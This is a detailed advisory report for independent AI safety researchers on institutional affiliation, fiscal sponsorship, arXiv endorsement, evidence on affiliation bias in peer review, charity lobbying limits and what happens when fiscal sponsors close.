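The Ronin Institute and IGDORE are institutes for scholars without a university affiliation. They don't normally pay their members, but members can usually list the institute as their affiliation on papers. Theiss Research, a similar US body, also administers grants for scientists who affiliate with it. Researcher A should get the current terms in writing before joining any of them, particularly on ethics review and journal access.

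A desk at LISA, the shared research office in London, offers more practical help but no obvious right to use LISA's name. Individuals, including those who mainly work elsewhere, can become Visiting Members, who can use the communal spaces, join LISA's Slack and reserve a coworking desk. Organisation Members can reserve fixed desks and private offices for their staff and run programmes in the building. LISA can withdraw any membership at its complete discretion, so Researcher B should not make plans for the year that depend on one.

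Access to colleagues may be worth more to a researcher than an institution's name. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at the safety organisation FAR AI, told LISA that working at LISA had made it possible to question a paper's author while following up on that work. LISA chose which testimonials to publish, but the benefit Miller described doesn't depend on the affiliation a researcher lists.

### Where a rule requires an affiliation

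Some funders support only researchers who belong to an institution. The AI Safety Fund described its recipients as independent researchers "affiliated with academic institutions, research institutions, NGOs, and social enterprises". On a plain reading, an unaffiliated researcher living on a direct grant could not apply, but might qualify as an employee of Ashgro.

That description dates from when the Meridian Institute ran the fund. Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects. An applicant should check the eligibility rules of any new call. OpenAI sets a similar condition for its research credits. A university affiliation can also support a visa application.

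Ethics review is harder to arrange without an institution. Suppose an independent researcher wants to pay 200 people to argue with a chatbot and measure how much it changes their minds. A university employee would send the plan to the university's ethics board. US federal rules on human subjects mainly cover federally funded research and institutions that have agreed to follow them, so they may not apply to an independent researcher with a private grant. But many journals and conferences ask whether an ethics board approved such a study.

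An independent researcher whose study needs ethics approval could pay a commercial review board, which often charges a few thousand dollars, or find a co-author whose university will review the plan. The researcher needs the approval before collecting any data. Joining a fiscal sponsor probably wouldn't help, because few sponsors are likely to have an ethics board.

Library access matters less in AI than in most fields, because researchers post many of their papers online for free. Someone who works on AI governance and relies on law journals will miss a university library more.

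### Posting to arXiv

Many AI researchers first publish on arXiv, which does not require an affiliation but does require new authors to be endorsed. Until January 21, 2026, an email address at a reputable university or research institution was enough. Since then, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to curb fraudulent submissions, a large share of them AI-generated.

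The change mostly affects newcomers at universities, who now need an endorser, as independent researchers without an institutional address already did. But a doctoral student can ask their supervisor, while an independent researcher may not know anyone who qualifies.

An institutional address still helps in some cases. arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page says that arXiv may automatically endorse people who have both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted. If A and a Berkeley student had both contributed to such a paper, only the student could qualify.

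To get an endorsement, B would start a submission, choose a category and receive an email with a link to forward to an endorser. The abstract page of each paper shows which of its authors can endorse, so the papers B cites are a good place to find one. Endorsers must have enough papers in the field from the past five years. They check that the work belongs in the category but do not have to verify that it is correct.

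arXiv considers mass requests inappropriate, and it can still reject a paper after an endorsement. At least one computer scientist asks for the full draft and runs an automated AI review before deciding whether to endorse it. B would do best to send a finished draft to one or two people whose work it builds on. If B had been through a programme such as MATS, a former mentor would be a better choice still.

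arXiv's computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after outside peer review, according to The Decoder. A conceptual essay that argues for a new safety research agenda could count as a position paper, so an independent researcher might have to post it elsewhere until a journal or conference accepts it. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

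### The argument that affiliation brings credibility

Advocates of fiscal sponsorship often say that a reputable sponsor makes a project more credible. The argument needs three premises:

1. Readers and reviewers use an author's affiliation as a signal of how good the work is.
2. An umbrella nonprofit's name carries that signal.
3. The signal is deserved, because the affiliation tells readers something true about the work.

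A could benefit from an undeserved signal, but readers would then be wrong to rely on it.

### Do reviewers respond to names and institutions?

Most major AI conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers, so an affiliation should make no difference there until the paper is published. The evidence on whether affiliation affects reviews comes mainly from experiments that showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others.

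One of the best-known experiments on how author identity affects peer review took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers into a group that could see authors' names and affiliations and a group that could not. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.58 for papers from top universities, 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from top companies. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive review from a blind reviewer would then have a chance of about 40%, 41% or 47%, respectively.

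Part of the difference may come from which papers each reviewer was assigned. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see who the authors were bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured ones from top institutions.

Fame made an even bigger difference in a later experiment. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent 3,299 invitations to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. They received 534 reports. The main comparison used the 313 from reviewers whose invitation had named no author. Among these reviewers, 65% of those who saw only Inoua's name on the manuscript recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's.

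Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment varied prominence but not affiliation. If its result applies more widely, a respectable institution may do little to help an unknown author. The penalty was smaller under the more ordinary condition in which the invitation named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted that invitation were less harsh, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of fully blind reviewers.

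*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) directly examines the effect of authors' institutions on review scores at a computational neuroscience conference with 657 submissions and 245 reviewers. Each submission went to two blind and two non-blind reviewers. Hiding authors' identities reduced the score gap between top-20 institutions and the rest by around 30%, and the gap between students and more senior authors by over 60%.

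The latest large study, *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Review there is officially anonymous, but reviewers can often tell who wrote a paper that is already on arXiv, so the study compared papers posted before the review began with papers that were not.

Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper was already online, but they rose faster for papers that were. The extra advantage between the least and most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. By comparison, if one of four reviewers moves up a single two-point step, the average rises by 0.5. The effect was largest for borderline papers, where a small change can decide the outcome. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate an upper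 bound, because authors who post early tend to come from better-known institutions. Waiting until after the review to post a preprint would probably gain a researcher little and would delay the work.

Other researchers have found almost no effect of institutional prestige on how scientists rate research. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts attributed to more or less prestigious universities. Any average difference in ratings was probably below 0.3 points on a 16-point scale. However, the disciplines did not include computer science, and the ratings had no consequences for anyone.

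Nearly all of these studies compare one institution with another, which is not A's situation. The closest evidence comes from Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 papers at an economics journal. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise it, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Many of them presumably worked for central banks or government agencies, so the result may not apply to someone who lists "independent researcher" as their affiliation.

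Reviewers also increasingly use AI, which can show similar biases. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten disguised papers from a leading journal. They attributed each to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious universities in the same states. The model gave lower quality scores in every field to papers attributed to the less prestigious universities, but affiliation had a smaller and mostly uncertain effect on its recommendations to reject.

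The pattern varies between models. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often raised weaker affiliations as a concern, while QwQ-32B occasionally gave the weaker affiliation the higher score. These models are now old. Zhao and colleagues tested five newer ones, and four of them rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for a famous senior researcher than for a little-known one. That test varied the author's record and left out the institution.

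A famous name or a top institution is fairly likely to help when reviewers can see it. It is much less clear whether having no institution hurts.

### Does an umbrella nonprofit's name help?

Nobody appears to have tested whether affiliation with an administrative charity such as Ashgro affects how reviewers judge a paper. A simple experiment would be to send reviewers the same paper with "independent researcher", "Ashgro" or the name of a mid-ranking university under the author's name. Without one, there is little reason to expect the results for Harvard or Google to apply to Ashgro. Most reviewers outside AI safety have probably never heard of it, and those inside the field may know that it mainly handles administration.

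A fiscal sponsor vets a project's purpose and its leader but does not normally peer-review the research, so Ashgro's approval is poor evidence that A's experiments are sound.

A fiscal sponsor's name shows that a charity has taken legal responsibility for the project, monitors its spending and can handle complaints. A company deciding whether to share confidential data with a researcher might care more about this accountability than about the researcher's publications.

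### Is the signal deserved?

Papers from prestigious institutions may be better on average. In Uchida's experiment, about 70% of the gap between institutions remained when reviewers could not see the authors, which suggests that much of it came from the submissions. But a reviewer who has read a submission can already judge its quality, so the institution's name is useful only if it adds information that the submission doesn't provide.

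Seeing authors' names seems to have added very little to reviewers' judgments. Uchida followed the reviewed papers for five years and found that blind reviewers chose about as well as reviewers who saw the names. The results ruled out an average difference of more than five citations between the two groups' choices. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, also found that both kinds of review predicted eventual publication about equally well. The two kinds of review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers' ratings are noisy.

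These results concern people who had read at least a summary of the work. A busy official with 40 papers may read only titles and names, and could reasonably use affiliation to decide which papers to open. Even then, a competitive grant or fellowship is better evidence for an independent researcher than a fiscal sponsor's name, because someone has judged the research plan.

Institutional prestige also affects grant decisions. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* reports that hiding applicants' identities reduced this bias in the first round of an award for young investigators. *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. This could matter for A, who has to win a new grant every year or so.

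### Hard cases

Suppose A works alone but has a website for the "Institute for Honest Models" and signs papers under that name. Sponsored projects often have names, but "institute" suggests colleagues and some internal checking, and a reader who discovers that neither exists may trust the paper less. It is safer to use "independent researcher" or, if it is true, the project's name followed by "a project of Ashgro". In London, B would also need official permission to use "institute" in a company or business name.

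Affiliation with an unknown institute may not impress anyone. In an experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors and reviewers recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine. The journals might have rejected several of these whatever names were on them, since peer review is inconsistent. When the AI conference now called NeurIPS sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that repeating the process would accept only 38–64% of the papers accepted the first time.

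If B rents a desk at LISA, listing LISA as an affiliation could mislead readers. Visiting Members get space and contacts, but LISA has not necessarily looked at B's research. B could ask LISA for permission to name it as an affiliation. Thanking LISA in the acknowledgements would describe the relationship more accurately.

By the usual convention, an affiliation on a paper shows where the author did the work, even if the fellowship has since ended. A researcher who finished the experiments during MATS and published six months later can list MATS and add a note that the work took place during the fellowship. A project begun afterwards should not list MATS. The researcher can keep the fellowship on a CV indefinitely, with its dates.

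### Publishing openly instead

Some independent researchers think they don't need an affiliation, because anyone can read their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and judge it. John Wentworth published most of his work there and won several grants without an institution. Another researcher wrote about alignment in their free time for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected the application, but someone passed it on, and another funder offered a grant a few months later.

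These examples show that public writing can build credibility, but people who posted for a year without success are less likely to write about it. One independent researcher warned newcomers that good ideas may not attract much interest or feedback on these forums. Public writing also works best with readers who already use the forums. A landlord or a bank will not read A's posts, and a French grantee found that a proper employment contract made it much easier to rent a flat or get a loan.

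Forums also show who wrote each post, so a familiar username may become an advantage in place of a famous institution. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage can be large. Still, a newcomer can earn a reputation on a forum without anyone's permission, which is not true of a university post. A year of clear public work would probably do more for A's credibility than a fiscal sponsor's name. B could also look for a co-author whom readers already know, provided that person really contributes to the paper.

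## Control by the fiscal sponsor and what happens when one closes

Under Model A, in which a project is legally part of its fiscal sponsor, Researcher A would still choose the research questions but would lose the final say over money, staff and contracts. If the sponsor closed, the researcher would also lose their employer and possibly the rest of the grant.

### What the researcher gives up

On most days A would barely notice the difference. *Thoughts from the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors Annual Conference* contrasts the fiscal sponsor's full legal authority with the "lived reality" that project leaders do most of the daily work under varying degrees of supervision. The authority matters when A wants to do something that the sponsor's staff have doubts about.

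The D.C. Bar advises fiscal sponsors to release money only after confirming that the project will spend it in a permissible way, and to audit any bank account the project uses. A could rent extra processors at any time as a direct grantee, but might have to wait for approval as an employee.

The fiscal sponsor also controls hiring, travel and contracts. If A wants to pay a student $5,000 to label data, the sponsor decides whether the student is an employee or a contractor and signs the agreement. It can turn down a work trip that its insurance does not cover. It may also refuse a confidentiality agreement with an AI company, because a badly drafted one could bind people on unrelated projects.

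A researcher may also lose control of the results, depending on the contract. A New Media Rights guide for small labs and research projects lists questions to settle before signing, including whether a researcher who leaves after a dispute can keep the research, equipment and project name.

### Elections and lobbying

Charity law bans the fiscal sponsor from supporting political candidates, but A could still campaign for one privately at the weekend, as long as A didn't use a work laptop or the fiscal sponsor's name.

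Charities may do some lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation. They can choose a test that caps lobbying spending at 20% of the first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. On Ashgro's 2024 expenses of $2.67 million, the cap would be about $283,000, shared among all its projects. If A spent $100,000 a year, A could use up to $20,000 of it for lobbying through A's own charity, but a proportional share of Ashgro's cap would be about $10,600. Charities that do not choose this test fall under a vaguer rule against "substantial" lobbying.

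None of this affects a researcher who studies the internals of models. It matters more in AI governance. Ashgro says it has to limit work such as a paper supporting proposed AI safety legislation. Comments on a regulator's draft rule don't count as lobbying under the tax rules, so A could write as many of those as the project needs.

### Why the fiscal sponsor needs the final say

Because a Model A project is part of its fiscal sponsor, the sponsor is legally responsible for what the project does. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor* recommends that a sponsor screen a new project as it would screen an organisation merging into it. If the project published a dataset containing strangers' private conversations, those people could sue the sponsor, which would still have to pay even if it had given up control over the project's work.

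Model C loosens this control but does not remove it. The IRS still expects the charity to keep records of how recipients spend the money and to fund only specific projects that further the charity's own purposes, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026).

### Whether shared liability makes projects timid

Some critics argue that putting many projects in one legal entity makes all of them too cautious. The best-known version of this argument is Elizabeth's *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* (2023). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work.

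Elizabeth argues that projects in one entity share legal risks almost equally, and that a scandal at one can damage the reputation of the rest. A risk that is worth taking for one project may not be worth taking for the group, in which case the fiscal sponsor forbids it. Even when nobody objects, asking everyone takes so long that people give up. *More centralisation* argues that merging organisations has clear benefits, but names concentrated legal risk as the biggest drawback, because one mistake "can take a lot of things down".

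Suppose researcher A wants to publish evidence that an AI company hid a dangerous test result, and there is a 1% chance that the company will sue and win $1 million. If A worked through a separate charity with $100,000, the charity could lose only that amount, so its expected loss would be $1,000. A fiscal sponsor with $3 million could lose the full $1 million, so its expected loss would be $10,000, most of which would fall on other people's projects. The sponsor therefore has reason to be ten times as worried. Its extra caution isn't necessarily excessive, because the small charity can ignore harm it could never pay for. The company could sue A personally in either case.

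Elizabeth had few public examples of this caution, as one would expect if projects keep quiet. In the main example, the leader of a sponsored project wanted to comment on a controversial issue and someone at the fiscal sponsor said no. When Elizabeth checked the story, the leader was no longer sure that publishing would have been wise, or that the refusal was final. The leader considered telling the story under their own name but didn't feel able to without consulting colleagues.

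### Effective Ventures after FTX

That fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects, including EA Funds and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. EV had taken money from FTX and its foundation, and two EV trustees also held positions at the foundation. When FTX collapsed, every project faced the possible consequences.

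Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity in January 2023, describes what followed in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). On legal advice, EV required central approval for any public statement about FTX. It eased the policy in February 2023 but still restricted comments on its own relationship with FTX. Will MacAskill, then a trustee, tried several times to publish a statement, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Robinson says the caution was deliberate because only some projects wanted to speak, while all of them would have borne the legal risk.

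This is much better evidence for Elizabeth's argument than the anonymous story, because someone who helped run EV confirms how the shared risk led to silence. Robinson thinks EV lost a good deal of trust because of the policy, but is unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

EV was also badly prepared. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered only the projects operating in the UK. EV spent over $750,000 in legal fees on the investigation it commissioned into its ties with FTX and on related work. The investigators found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. A fiscal sponsor that had more lawyers and didn't depend so heavily on one donor might have been less restrictive.

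### Replies to the argument

Rethink Priorities is the fiscal sponsor of Ozzie Gooen's research organisation, QURI. Gooen told Elizabeth that nothing similar had happened there. He valued having an experienced operations team that would find a replacement if QURI's contact left. Elizabeth replied that EV had also approved everything until the crisis. That seems right, since a few quiet years are weak evidence of how a fiscal sponsor would behave in a lawsuit.

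Pooling also lets projects share legal expertise. If 30 projects share a lawyer who costs $150,000 a year, each pays $5,000. On its own, a project could buy only a few hours of advice for $5,000, and might hold back a harmless publication because nobody was available to explain that the risk was small. EV's experience partly supports this. Its staff often found, when they pressed outside lawyers to explain their advice, that the advice was too broad and people could safely say more.

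Separate organisations have other drawbacks. One reader commenting on *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023), EV's announcement of its break-up, estimated that a small organisation needs five board members, so a decentralised movement would have to fill several hundred seats. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Elizabeth's post was less worried, and estimated that getting charitable status takes about four extra hours of work and a wait of several months. Four hours would be little work for A, but A would still need a board and have to file annual returns.

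One intermediate option is Model L, in which the project is a company owned by the fiscal sponsor. Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who works on fiscal sponsorship at Rethink Priorities, pointed out that most liabilities stay with the project under this model. Elizabeth guessed that a shared entity is not worth it for several large organisations but still makes sense for short projects. A's 12-month grant would count as short.

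### Four closures and withdrawals

AI Safety Support, which offered newcomers coaching and fiscal sponsorship, announced an indefinite pause in 2023. It had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor who could have paid for another year hesitated, assuming the fund was delaying because of some hidden concern. The fund was actually short of money, which AI Safety Support's head learned only after announcing the pause. By then the head was burnt out and no longer wanted to run the organisation.

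The projects were largely unaffected, because the Australian charity behind AI Safety Support kept hosting them. But one researcher had hoped it would be able to sponsor UK work visas within a year or two, and said that losing this prospect might affect their decision to move. The head later started Ashgro.

The Open Collective Foundation, a US fiscal sponsor for community groups, was far larger. In *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, Strode (2024) told more than 600 projects on February 28, 2024, that the foundation was closing. It had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to handle the growth. In an email to projects, the foundation added that its business model could not support its many complex services and the fees it paid for its technology platform.

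Projects had 16 days before the foundation stopped accepting donations, and about four months before their staff lost their jobs. They had until September 30 to spend their money or move it to another charity. Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that many projects had found new fiscal sponsors or founded charities, and many others had shut down. The foundation then froze the remaining accounts. A researcher whose next grant payment was due in April would have needed a new fiscal sponsor within weeks.

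EV chose to separate from its projects once it had settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate. It paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to Robinson's December 2023 announcement, this money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported the settlement, so new donations to the projects would not pay for it. However, some projects had already spent money that FTX promised but never paid, in effect using up EV's unrestricted funds.

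Most of EV's projects wanted to leave, and its boards expected the process to take up to two years. 80,000 Hours (2025) finished leaving in May 2025, with a company to run the work, a charity to receive donations and a separate board for each. Robinson acknowledges that independence is harder on small projects, which have to run their own operations.

The Meridian Institute was a US nonprofit that mainly helped groups solve public policy problems. It was also a fiscal sponsor, and it ran the AI Safety Fund before the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum dates Meridian's closure announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's own notice is dated May 12 (Meridian Institute, 2025). Meridian blamed a shrinking supply of work and the funding environment for US nonprofits. It laid off most of its staff and planned to move the organisations it sponsored to other fiscal sponsors within four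 months. It does not appear to have published where they went. The AI Safety Fund continued, and the Forum announced new grantees that December.

### When the money is gone

None of these four organisations appears to have lost money it was holding for projects. Two fiscal sponsors outside AI safety did.

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia ended its fiscal sponsorship on December 31, 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025) reports that one of its projects, a youth film programme, believed it had that amount. The federation failed to pay the programme's rent in March and its staff in August. It had let some projects spend more than they had and covered the gap with other projects' money, and the balances it reported to projects were often wrong or out of date. WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* reports that a financial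 review found losses of $426,081 across 24 active projects. A campaign by the affected groups puts the total at $719,812 across 62 projects.

The International Humanities Center, a California fiscal sponsor with over 200 projects, collapsed in the winter of 2011–12, and about $1 million disappeared. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act* (2012) shows there were warning signs. At the end of 2009, the centre had about $456,000 in cash and savings to cover some $1.55 million in restricted funds, so it could have paid projects at most 29 cents on the dollar. Its unrestricted funds had been negative since the start of 2008.

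Labeling the fund "restricted" would not alone have protected it. Nonprofit Brief explains that the legal restriction comes from what the fiscal sponsor promised its donors. If A's funder gave the money for A's project and the sponsor accepted it on those terms, charitable trust and contract law forbid the sponsor from using it for anything else. Without such a promise, listing the money under the project's name in the accounts does not legally restrict it.

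In a US bankruptcy, a charity's ordinary creditors generally can't claim money it holds in trust for a specific purpose, though lawyers may dispute whether a particular grant created a trust. The money also has to be traceable. Suppose A's project has $60,000 left on paper. If the fiscal sponsor kept it in a separate account, the whole sum could probably move to another charity. If it went into a shared account that now holds only 29% of what the projects are owed, dividing the balance proportionally would leave A's project about $17,400. Projects can't recover money that the fiscal sponsor has already spent and cannot replace.

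The state attorney general can enforce the restrictions, but A cannot force the attorney general to do so. A might have a claim under the fiscal sponsorship contract. As an employee, A could also claim unpaid wages, which rank ahead of most ordinary debts up to a limit. Any remaining restricted money must still serve the project's charitable purpose, so A could not keep it as compensation for losing the job.

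### Terms to ask for

A fiscal sponsor may not rewrite its contract for one small project, but A should at least ask for these terms:

- Separate accounting. The fiscal sponsor should agree to hold the grant in a restricted fund for the project, never lend it to other projects and send monthly statements. The Philadelphia statements were wrong, so A should also check the latest audit or tax return to see whether cash and easily sold investments cover all restricted funds.
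- Notice. Four months would give A time to find another fiscal sponsor. The contract should also require immediate warning if the fiscal sponsor misses a payroll or cannot pay a project's bills.
- Transfer to a successor. Leaving Model A does not entitle A to a refund. The fiscal sponsor makes a new grant to whoever takes over, which must be able to use the money for the same purpose. The contract should commit it to transferring the balance to a suitable charity that A proposes. NOPI's *11 Questions Charitable Projects Should Ask a Fiscal Sponsor* notes that unspent grants need permission to move, so A could ask the funder to agree in the original grant letter.
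- Ownership of work. Besides an open licence for the paper and code, A should ask to keep the data, drafts, project name and online accounts. If the fiscal sponsor wants to replace A as leader, it should have to consult the funder first.
- Continuity for visa holders. People on H-1B and O-1 visas usually have at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new visa sponsor, change status or leave. Researcher B should ask to stay on the payroll until a successor has filed a petition, as long as the project has money, and should keep copies of all immigration papers.

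If B's H-1B was exempt from the annual cap, the successor should be exempt too, because B might otherwise have to enter the lottery.

A fiscal sponsor that becomes insolvent may break all these promises, so it is safer to keep less money with it at any one time. If the funder pays the whole $100,000 at the start and the sponsor fails a month later, A's project could lose more than $90,000 before fees. With quarterly payments, it could lose at most $25,000, and the funder could send the rest elsewhere.

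### Why support organisations are hard to fund

A fiscal sponsor that relies on a 7% fee needs about $1.43 million in grants, or 14 researchers like A, to pay for one employee who costs $100,000 a year. If funders cut their grants by a third, the sponsor's fee income also falls by a third, but its audit and tax returns cost about the same. Ashgro is exposed to this risk because it pays for its operations mainly from fees.

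Grants let an organisation serve people who could never pay enough in fees, but they can make the organisation dependent on one or two funding decisions. At AI Safety Support, one fund's delay put off other donors. Some organisations combine fees and grants. SparkWell, for example, charges fees but also received a grant from EA Funds to build its programme. The Open Collective Foundation closed despite receiving $250,000 in general support from the Ford Foundation for the two years to July 2024.

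Donors have understandable reasons to hesitate before funding a fiscal sponsor. A $100,000 grant to a researcher may produce a paper with a clear result. The same amount given to a fiscal sponsor pays for bookkeeping, and much of the benefit goes to projects that other donors chose, so each donor would rather someone else paid.

Waiting for a large grant is dangerous too. The International Humanities Center charged projects 10% but hoped for a $15 million grant to expand, and its director imagined sponsoring more than 1,000 projects by 2012. The director said the foundation delayed the grant when the economy worsened in 2008, and Nonprofit Quarterly reports that it never came.

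After that collapse, Colvin (2012) stressed in *Doing Right by the Projects* that fiscal sponsors need unrestricted funds to cover their overheads. A donor could fund a reserve for this with a single grant. Six months of Ashgro's 2024 management costs, for example, would be about $176,000. A reserve of that size could pay for the staff needed to move every project and its money to another organisation, though it would not make an unsustainable business model work.
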